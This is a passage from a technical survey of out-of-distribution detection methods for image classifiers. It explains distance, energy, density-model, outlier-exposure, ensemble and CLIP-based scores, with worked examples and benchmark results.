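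The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance d₀², which comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class:

smallest d_c² − d₀².

This removes deviations that are as unusual for the whole training set as for the class. Suppose the example has two more classes of equal size, centred on (−9, 0) and (9, 0). The overall variance of the first feature is now 58, because the classes are spread along it, while the variance of the second is still 0.25. The relative score is 2.1 for (3, 0) and 0 for (0, 2), so the ranking has reversed. That helps if the second feature is irrelevant to the classes, such as background brightness, but it discards a real warning if the feature varies little because all familiar objects have something in common.

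Müller and Hein addressed a different problem, the length of the feature vector, in *Mahalanobis++* (2025). They found that length often correlates strongly with the Mahalanobis score, so unfamiliar pictures with short feature vectors can be mistaken for familiar ones. To correct this, they divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances.

An example using ordinary Euclidean distance shows why rescaling can help. Suppose two classes have means (5, 0) and (0, 5). An unfamiliar picture has the short vector (1, 1), which points midway between the classes, and a familiar one has the long vector (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly at the first class. The unfamiliar vector is closer to its nearest mean, at a distance of 4.1, than the familiar one is, at 5.0. After all vectors are rescaled to length 1, the means are about (1, 0) and (0, 1),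 and the distances become 0.77 for the unfamiliar picture and 0.05 for the familiar one. Müller and Hein also found that the rescaled features follow the assumed bell shape more closely.

The length of a feature vector can also help detection. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the same rescaling to the energy score on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and the AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.649. Long feature vectors produce large logits, so rescaling removes much of what the energy score measures.

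### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score drops the assumption that classes are bell-shaped. Developers store the feature vectors of the training pictures, and the score for a new input is its distance to the k-th closest of them:

r_k(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖.

KNN assumes only that familiar inputs land where training features are dense. In the earlier example, (3, 0) would have many close neighbours and (0, 2) very few, so KNN should also rank (0, 2) as less familiar, without estimating a variance. If k is 1, a single odd training picture can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. A larger k guards against this, but if k is larger than the number of training pictures in a class, some of the k neighbours must come from other classes.

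The stored features take up a lot of memory. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training pictures, and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, computes 2,048 features for each. At four bytes per number, the full set takes about 10.5 gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the means and covariance used in the Mahalanobis score.

### Clipped activations and a virtual class

ReAct caps the classifier's features before computing another score, usually energy. It replaces any feature above a limit t with t, then recomputes the logits. The limit is a high percentile of the feature values for familiar inputs. With a limit of 2, the features (0.5, 9, 0.8) become (0.5, 2, 0.8). The method is based on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs often get large logits from a few abnormally strong features, so that clipping lowers their logits much more than those of familiar inputs.

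ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits. Developers first find the directions along which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside those directions is its residual r, and ViM turns the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class, z₀ = α‖r‖. The constant α makes this logit about as large, on average, as the maximum logit of the training pictures. The detection score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

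e^(z₀) / (e^(z₀) + Σ_c e^(z_c)).

If pictures A and B both had a virtual logit of 7, the score would be 0.04 for A and 0.95 for B. An input can therefore seem unfamiliar because its logits are low, its residual is long, or both.

| Score | Preparation | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | None | A calculation on the logits |
| ODIN | Choose T and ε | One backward and one more forward pass |
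| Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++ | Class means and covariance from labelled training data | A distance to every class |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one mean and covariance for all classes together | One further distance |
| KNN | Store the training features and choose k | A search through the stored features |
| ReAct | A percentile of familiar features | Clip the features and recompute the logits |
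| ViM | Main directions and α from training features | One projection |

Park and colleagues timed the methods on ImageNet with one A100 graphics processor. Relative Mahalanobis and KNN were slow both to set up and to run, while ViM was slow mainly to set up.

### Results on far-OOD benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Park and colleagues reprint many of its results beside their own. The table below gives the AUROC averaged over the far-OOD collections for classifiers trained on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Their far-OOD collections contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the collections are iNaturalist (plants and other living things), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

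| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.742 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.864 |
| KNN | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.804 | 0.937 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.927 |

ViM scores best on CIFAR-10, relative Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100 and ReAct on ImageNet. ReAct raises the energy score's AUROC from 0.895 to 0.937 on ImageNet but lowers it slightly on CIFAR-10. ODIN beats the plain MSP on two datasets and does worse on the third, despite its extra passes through the network.

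AUROC can vary widely between collections, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.898 on Textures but only 0.637 on iNaturalist. Energy is steadier, at 0.887 and 0.906. The relative Mahalanobis score rises to 0.872 on iNaturalist but falls to 0.861 on Textures, perhaps because subtracting the background distance removes part of what made the textures stand out.

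Published FPR@95 figures are harder to compare. Lee and Kang tested the energy score on iNaturalist with the same ResNet-50 model as OpenOOD v1.5, and both report an AUROC of 0.906. But the FPR@95 is 53.7% in Lee and Kang's results and 31.3% in the table that Park and colleagues reprint. The two figures likely differ because they use different definitions of FPR@95. Lee and Kang report the rate of missed anomalies, while the 31.3% is probably the rate of false alarms.

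### The same scores on other classifiers

The ImageNet column above describes a single model. Lee and Kang tested the scores on 11 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, and the feature-based scores did best on average. Mahalanobis++ had the highest far-OOD AUROC of the established scores, at 0.923, followed by ViM at 0.912 and KNN at 0.897. ReAct had 0.865, the MSP 0.852 and energy 0.785. The comparison favoured KNN, ViM and ReAct, because Lee and Kang gave each the setting that worked best on the test pictures themselves.

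Energy's low average comes from a few models on which it fails almost completely. The next table gives far-OOD averages from Lee and Kang's results for four of the 11 classifiers. The two ResNet-50 models differ only in their training.

| Score | ResNet-50, first recipe | ResNet-50, second recipe | ConvNeXt-B | MobileNetV3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.808 | 0.817 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.888 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.895 |
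| ReAct | 0.933 | 0.551 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| KNN | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.919 | 0.735 |
| ViM | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.934 | 0.760 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.775 |

With the second training recipe, energy is hardly better than guessing, and ReAct, which is built on energy, does little better. The maximum logit drops less, to 0.759. This would fit the earlier example, in which many middling logits outweighed one high one, but Lee and Kang did not test that explanation. They trained their own CIFAR-100 models without label smoothing or mixup, two common training techniques, because both change the geometry of the features.

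Feature-based scores are also unreliable on some models. On MobileNetV3-L, a small network designed for phones, Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.895 for energy. A developer who chose a score based on the average over 11 models would have chosen poorly for this one.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the pictures they are tested on. Rozumnyi and colleagues paired eight large classifiers with 21 detectors. With their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, seven detectors each came first on at least one of 14 earlier image collections. Mahalanobis++ came first on six, the most of any detector, including Textures and OpenImage-O. ViM did best on pictures of plants, accepting 1.2% of them as familiar at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures.

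Changing the classifier often mattered more than changing the score. On OpenImage-O, the best of the 21 detectors accepted 44.9% of the unfamiliar pictures with a ResNet-50, while the best with ConvNeXtV2-L accepted 5.5%. Part of this gain may come from the larger model's additional training on ImageNet-21k, a much bigger collection with many more classes, which may have included some of the "unfamiliar" objects.

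Some apparent errors are faults in the benchmarks. Several far-OOD collections contain pictures of objects that do belong to an ImageNet class, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 full collections with small samples from which other researchers had removed such pictures by hand. With the best detector for EVA02-L on each version, the share of accepted pictures fell from 21.2% to 9.7% on Textures and from 25.3% to 9.2% on Places, a collection of scenes. On Places, the best detector also changed from NNGuide to Mahalanobis++.

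Newer scores have improved the averages, but by less than a change of classifier can. Lee and Kang's own score, VarRatio, compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes:

log(min_c d_c²) − log(Var_c d_c²).

An input gets a high score if it is far from every class and about equally far from all of them. VarRatio has no constant to tune, and its far-OOD average on the 11 ImageNet classifiers was 0.938, compared with 0.923 for Mahalanobis++. When 5% of familiar pictures were rejected, it missed 29.5% of the far-OOD ones, compared with 34.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 53.6% for the MSP. On six CIFAR-100 classifiers, VarRatio and Mahalanobis++ each missed about 69%. Park and colleagues measured how sharply energy curves around the feature vector and combined this with ReAct. The combined method had an average AUROC of 0.879 over four benchmarks, counting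 near-OOD and far-OOD pictures together, compared with 0.863 for ReAct alone.

### Constants tuned on unfamiliar pictures

Several of these scores have constants that researchers often choose using unfamiliar pictures. The original Mahalanobis method combined distances from several layers of the network, and its developers fitted a weight for each layer using both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

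Lee and Kang measured how much of the benefit of such fitting remains on a new kind of unfamiliar picture. They fitted a detector on half of one unfamiliar collection and tested it on the other half, which shows whether the detector has merely memorised individual pictures. They then fitted it on all the other collections and tested it on the same pictures as before. Only this second test shows whether the detector has learned to recognise one particular collection, which would be useless against inputs from anywhere else.

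A simple linear detector that used the full feature vector had an average AUROC on ImageNet of 0.989 in the first test and 0.917 in the second. At a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar pictures, it missed 5% of the unfamiliar ones when its training included pictures from their collection and 35% when it did not. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 that VarRatio achieved without any unfamiliar pictures. These averages include near-OOD collections.

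Tuning a single constant did no such damage. Lee and Kang tuned the weight of the variance term in a Mahalanobis-type score, and the AUROC on other collections was practically the same whether they chose it on the benchmark's tuning collection or on those collections' neighbours. Choosing k for KNN or the clipping limit for ReAct on the tuning collection is probably sound too, since each is also a single number, but Lee and Kang didn't test those cases.

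## Density models, outlier examples and ensembles

The scores in the previous section need only a trained classifier. Developers with more computing power can also train a separate model of what familiar inputs look like, show the classifier some unfamiliar examples during training, or train several classifiers and compare their answers. Another option is to use a model that links pictures to text to compare a picture with the names of things the classifier was never meant to recognise.

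### Likelihood and its failure

A density model learns p(x), the distribution of the inputs, and needs no class labels. It gives each new input a likelihood, which should be high where training examples are common and low where they are rare. The idea of rejecting low-likelihood inputs goes back at least to 1994, and it looks like the most direct way to detect an unfamiliar input.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can fail badly at detecting out-of-distribution pictures. They trained a density model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers,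 so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, and the model gave a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Two other kinds of density model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood, and averaging five Glow models did not help.

Reversing the score would not fix this, because Glow ranked the same two datasets correctly when it was trained on house numbers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested another density model trained on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was 0.158 on house numbers but 1.000 on one kind of random noise. Reversing that model's score would catch most of the house numbers but miss all of the noise.

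### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

An input can have a high likelihood and still be nothing like the training data. For example, a Gaussian with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is densest at its centre, but its samples lie far from there. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each. Their fluctuations largely cancel out, so the sum is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. Practically every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the centre.

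In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at the centre is about e^500 times the density at a typical sample, yet samples almost never land near the centre. The probability of landing in a small region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, and the region near the centre has almost no volume compared with the shell at radius 31.6, where most samples lie.

A second source with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.9 produces samples about 28.5 from the centre, where the first Gaussian is denser. Under the first Gaussian, these samples typically have a likelihood e^95 times that of its own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers, much like the second source, have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 but vary less. Using an approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow, they predicted that house numbers would be more likely whatever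 values the model's parameters took. Fading pictures towards grey also raised their likelihood, and pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

A typicality test rejects inputs with a likelihood that is too high as well as those with one that is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take a group of M inputs and flag it if

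|(1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H| > ε.

H is the average of −log p over the training data, and ε is set by repeatedly drawing groups of the same size from held-out familiar data. For a single input to the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the left-hand side is half the absolute difference between 1,000 and the input's squared distance from the centre. It is 500 for an input at the centre, about 95 for one from the narrower source, and usually below 45 for a genuine sample.

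With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten, while flagging about 1% of groups of familiar images. But a monitor usually has to judge one input at a time and can't assume that the next nine will come from the same source. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods. It flagged only about 20% of groups of CIFAR-100 pictures, even with 150 pictures in a group. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar kinds of photograph, which would be enough to produce similar likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common. "Unusual and borderline requests to language models" covers Ganguly and colleagues' filter for harmful requests, which applies typicality to prompts.

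The likelihood ratio goes after a different cause, which is that much of a likelihood can come from the background. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a density model on pictures of clothing and found that it gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, mainly because digits have more black background. They then trained a second model, p₀, on copies of the training data with some values replaced at random. The replacements destroy shapes but leave general statistics roughly intact. The score is

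log p(x) − log p₀(x),

which is higher for familiar inputs. If both models handle the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance for much the same reason.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. A harder test used fragments of bacterial DNA, each 250 letters long. The familiar fragments came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar ones from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The share of the letters G and C had distorted the likelihood in this test, and the ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. Detection was worse for bacteria that were genetically closer to the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using a separate set of unfamiliar data, such as bacteria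 discovered between 2011 and 2016, and a developer may not have such data.

### Detection with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To use one as a detector, developers add noise to a new input, let the model remove the noise, and measure how far the result is from the original. This reconstruction error should be larger for unfamiliar inputs, but *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that it can be smaller.

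In their example, all familiar inputs lie on two parallel sheets and all unfamiliar ones lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet a familiar input came from, so the prediction with the smallest expected error is close to the midpoint. That prediction is nearly right for the unfamiliar inputs but wrong for the familiar ones. More generally, a low error shows that an input is easy to denoise, and an unfamiliar picture can be easier to denoise than a familiar one.

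DUO therefore adds a second score based on how sensitive the model is to small changes. It nudges the noisy picture in 32 random directions and records how much the features in one of the model's middle layers move. The score is the strength of this response along its three strongest directions. In the example with two sheets, uncertainty about which sheet is right makes an ideal denoiser more sensitive near the midpoint, so this kind of score still works where reconstruction error fails. DUO puts both scores on a common scale and takes a weighted sum, using only familiar data to choose the weight.

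Javid and colleagues tested 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces. DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the next best method, 0.701 for the typicality test and 0.584 for likelihood from a diffusion model. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the pair on which the problem was first found, its AUROC was 0.986. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was only 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on celebrity faces, which is close to chance. Its average on a separate near-OOD benchmark was 0.835. Each picture takes 0.28 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so a monitor handling pictures one at a time could check three or four a second. That is fast enough for medical scans but too slow to check every frame from a car's camera.

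### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about foreign examples. Hendrycks and colleagues take a collection of outliers, which are inputs from outside the familiar classes, and add a second term to the usual training loss:

−log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)].

Here x is a familiar input with label y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training minimises the average of this loss. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability. If the cat-and-dog classifier is 95% sure that a photograph of a chair is a cat, the term in brackets is 1.52. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the classifier gives each class 50%. The monitor can then use the maximum softmax probability as before.

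In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, training with outliers raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 over several unfamiliar collections, none of which had supplied the training outliers. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar pictures, the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The method can also train a density model to give outliers lower likelihoods. This raised the AUROC of the model that had failed on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, still well below the classifier's.

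The choice of outliers determines which cues the classifier learns. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar pictures with added noise, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Pictures from an image generator helped less than real photographs. Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved as the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all beyond that. Many of the experiments used only about 1% of a web collection of 80 million pictures, and cutting that sample to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference.

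The outliers don't have to resemble the inputs the monitor will later catch. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But if the outliers differ from familiar inputs in a trivial way, such as text formatting, the classifier can reach a low loss by learning only that difference. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise. Developers of wake-word detectors apply the same idea by training on confusable phrases.

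Some developers have few outliers to choose from. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare and a varied collection of them is hard to assemble. Their method, designed for text, learns a measure of distance from the familiar data. It can be trained without outliers, but when some are available, an added term pushes them further away. Lu and colleagues describe several other methods that generate outliers by sampling from sparsely populated regions of the classifier's feature space.

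### Adding an "anything else" class

A more obvious way to use outliers is to give them their own class, so that the cat-and-dog classifier can label an input "anything else". Training then teaches the classifier to give outliers a high probability of belonging to the new class, whereas outlier exposure trains it to split the probability evenly between "cat" and "dog".

Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with an extra class were less competitive, even when trained with outliers. A possible reason is that the classifier has to learn features that mark an input as "anything else", and a new kind of object may not have them. If the outliers were all furniture, the extra class may come to mean furniture, and the classifier could still label an aeroplane as a cat. Outlier exposure also depends on its examples, so the two methods differ in degree. "Whether an unusual score means an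 unfamiliar input" covers experiments on the limits of both methods.

Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches using randomly altered familiar inputs as the outliers. On bacterial DNA, the AUROC was 0.634 for an ordinary classifier, 0.652 with an extra class and 0.669 with training towards an even split. On clothing against digits, it was 0.877 with an extra class and 0.904 with training towards an even split, but results varied so much between training runs that this difference may be due to chance. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this kind of outlier worked poorly, so both methods might do better with real examples.

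### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points and with the training data in different orders. The training data push the models towards similar answers on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar input, such as an aeroplane, because nothing in training pushed them to agree on it.

Disagreement helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not resolve it. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane, the uncertainty is epistemic because it has seen no examples of one. Hofmann and colleagues note that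 unfamiliar prompts to a language model have high epistemic uncertainty, which makes this kind more useful for detection.

Suppose four classifiers each give the blurred photograph 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog". For the aeroplane, two are 99% sure of "cat" and two are 99% sure of "dog". The average is 50% for each class in both cases, so the averaged probabilities can't tell the two pictures apart. A common measure of disagreement takes the entropy of the average and subtracts the average entropy of the individual answers:

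H(average of p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

This is 0 for the blurred photograph and 0.64 for the aeroplane, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

Ren and colleagues tested ensembles that averaged the classifiers' probabilities. The table gives AUROCs from their experiments, in which all the classifier-based methods used small networks.

| Method | Clothing against digits | Bacterial DNA |
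|---|---|---|
| One classifier, MSP | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 0.857 | 0.695 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.942 | 0.525 |
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |

Most of the benefit came from the first five classifiers, so a small ensemble is enough to get most of it, which matters because each classifier is another full model to train and run. The ensembles improved on a single classifier in both tests, whereas the Mahalanobis score did very well on one and barely beat guessing on the other.

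An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. All five Glow models assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures, so averaging them did not correct the error. The WAIC score penalises disagreement by subtracting the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average. In Ren and colleagues' test, WAIC with five models had an AUROC of only 0.221 at distinguishing clothing from digits.

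### Comparing a picture with names outside the list

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text. It turns a picture into a vector h and a piece of text into a vector e, and their cosine similarity, cos(h, e), is higher when the text fits the picture. CLIP can sort pictures into any list of classes without further training by choosing the name with the highest similarity. Here "unfamiliar" means only that the right name is not on the list, so an aeroplane can be unfamiliar even though CLIP's training data may include thousands of them.

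Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use this knowledge in a method called NegLabel. Alongside the K class names, it compares each picture with M negative labels, which are names of other things. The score is the share of the total match that goes to the class names:

S(x) = Σ_i e^(cos(h, e_i)/τ) / [Σ_i e^(cos(h, e_i)/τ) + Σ_j e^(cos(h, ẽ_j)/τ)].

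The first sum runs over the class names and the last over the negative labels, and τ is a temperature that magnifies small differences in similarity. The score S is higher for familiar pictures. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a picture of an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.15 to "cat", 0.14 to "dog" and 0.30 to the negative label "aeroplane". A softmax over "cat" and "dog" alone would give "cat" a probability of 73%. With the negative label included, S is less than one in a million.

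The negative labels come from WordNet, a large database of English words. Jiang and colleagues measure how far each noun and adjective lies from the class names in CLIP's text space, and keep the 10,000 most distant. This excludes words that would match familiar pictures, but it also makes near misses harder to detect. "Fox" is close in meaning to "dog", so it is among the words most likely to be excluded, and the detector would then have to recognise a picture of a fox by its similarity to less fitting words.

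Familiar pictures can also match negative labels by accident. If a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat", 0.22 to "dog" and 0.20 to each of 10,000 negative labels, S falls to 0.69, even though no negative label fits well. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error from cases where one negative text outweighs the class names. Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by splitting the negative labels into groups, computing S for each group and averaging the scores, so that one bad match affects only its own group's score.

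NegLabel reached an AUROC of 0.942 on ImageNet without training on ImageNet pictures, but its advantage depends on the class names. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared it with MCM, a softmax score that uses only the class names, at thresholds that kept 95% of familiar pictures. With ImageNet as the familiar data, NegLabel accepted 13.1 percentage points fewer unfamiliar pictures than MCM. It accepted 6.8 points more when the familiar data was CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points more when it was handwritten digits. About 90% of the negative labels were the same in all three cases, so the selection rule hardly adapted to the task. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers the differences between ImageNet and other photographs well, but not the differences that matter for the other datasets.

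Later methods choose the negative labels in other ways. AdaNeg adjusts its comparison points during use, based on pictures that look unfamiliar, according to *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). *NegAS* (2026) detects unfamiliar objects within a larger picture. It has a language model propose candidate labels and keeps those least similar to the class names, so it too tends to discard the names of near misses.

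## Whether an unusual score means an unfamiliar input

The second premise of the safety argument is that a score can show that an input is unfamiliar, but Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure something else. Mahalanobis distance and other feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The MSP and other output-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between its labels. Many unfamiliar inputs do have distant features or an uncertain label, so the scores often work. But they can miss an unfamiliar aeroplane that has neither and flag an ordinary cat that has both. Li and colleagues conclude that a better formula will not fix detectors built on a classifier that has learned only the familiar classes.

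### When the features miss the difference

Li and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of CIFAR-10 pictures (planes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on pictures of dogs. The network sorted its own three classes with 95% accuracy, but that task didn't require a feature that separates cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

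No formula could do much better with those features. To estimate how much error the features make unavoidable, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. Each oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, then tested on new pictures from the same two sources. A real monitor can't be trained this way, because it would need examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will encounter. Even with this training, the oracles could not cleanly separate familiar pictures from those in ImageNet-OOD, the hardest collection, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues treat the gap between an oracle's AUROC and a perfect AUROC as error that no feature-based score can remove.

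A linear oracle could miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find. But when Lee and Kang replaced the linear detector with a neural network in a similar test, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.003 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The limit therefore seems to lie in the features, at least those from the last layer, the only layer these tests used.

Real scores do worse than the oracle, largely because they add up too many features. Only a few of a classifier's features may differ between familiar pictures and a given kind of unfamiliar picture, and random variation in the others can hide the difference. Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features vary, kept the best-performing 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers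 (networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches), this nearly closed the gap with the oracle.

Developers can't use this method, because choosing the directions requires the unfamiliar pictures. The 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. On the two transformers, neither improved much on the plain Mahalanobis score, and some results were worse.

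Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests across seven datasets. Each test measured how a model's internal representation moves when parts of the network are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could tell them apart with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar inputs closed the gap. The gap was small for scanned memos, where the AUROC was 0.985 with labels and 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score, which is still a useful detector. It was much larger for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the AUROC was 0.882 with labels and between 0.51 and 0.60 without.

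### When the label is uncertain for other reasons

A photograph of a cat and a dog together would leave the classifier undecided, although both animals are familiar. Many ImageNet pictures likewise show objects from several classes but carry only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these pictures and found that output-based scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD pictures, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Pictures of striped surfaces produced the opposite error. ImageNet has no class for them, but the classifiers were as confident about them as about familiar pictures, and every output-based score did little better than guessing.

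Li and colleagues then tested 14 classifiers on three unfamiliar collections, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the MSP accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy scores each accepted more than 60%. Individual results varied widely. For example, the entropy score accepted 86% of ImageNet-OOD pictures with a small network, ResNet-18, but only 33% of textures with the largest model. The averages are too high to rely on these scores alone, but they don't show that the scores are uninformative.

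Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, a kind of text missing from its training data, and at least 95% of the pairs had scores that counted as familiar. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data. The model may have judged many of them correctly, and rejecting those would have had no benefit.

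### Two bell curves and a density model

A density model of familiar inputs seems to address the right question. But whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on how often the other source produces it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are

π p_out(x) / ((1 − π) p_in(x)),

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the familiar and unfamiliar sources and π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. A density model supplies only p_in.

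Li and colleagues illustrate the problem using single numbers as inputs. Familiar numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The density model is a bell curve with the same standard deviation and a mean μ that the developer can choose. The detector treats numbers with a low density under this model as unfamiliar. When μ is 0, the model exactly matches the distribution of familiar numbers. The detector then ranks numbers by their distance from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855.

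Since the unfamiliar numbers lie to the right, a better rule is to treat larger numbers as more suspicious. A very negative μ produces this rule, because a number's distance from μ then increases with the number. The AUROC rises towards 0.921, the highest any score can reach on this problem, even though the model now fits the familiar numbers very poorly.

The example depends on knowing where the unfamiliar numbers are. If their mean were −2 instead of 2, the detector with a very negative μ would have an AUROC of about 0.079, while the accurate model would still have 0.855. An accurate density is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who knows nothing about the other source, even though it is not the best detector for any particular source.

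Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods of unfamiliar pictures to errors in the estimated densities, which suggests that better estimates would improve detection. Li and colleagues found a case where better estimates made detection worse. They used the Mahalanobis score, which amounts to a density model of the features. As they gradually replaced its measured covariance with a generic one that ignores how the features vary, the model fitted ImageNet worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

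### Outliers, extra classes and ensembles

Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted pictures of the ten familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy ones, which a good model should handle. They used one small network and one outlier collection, so the size of the loss may differ with others.

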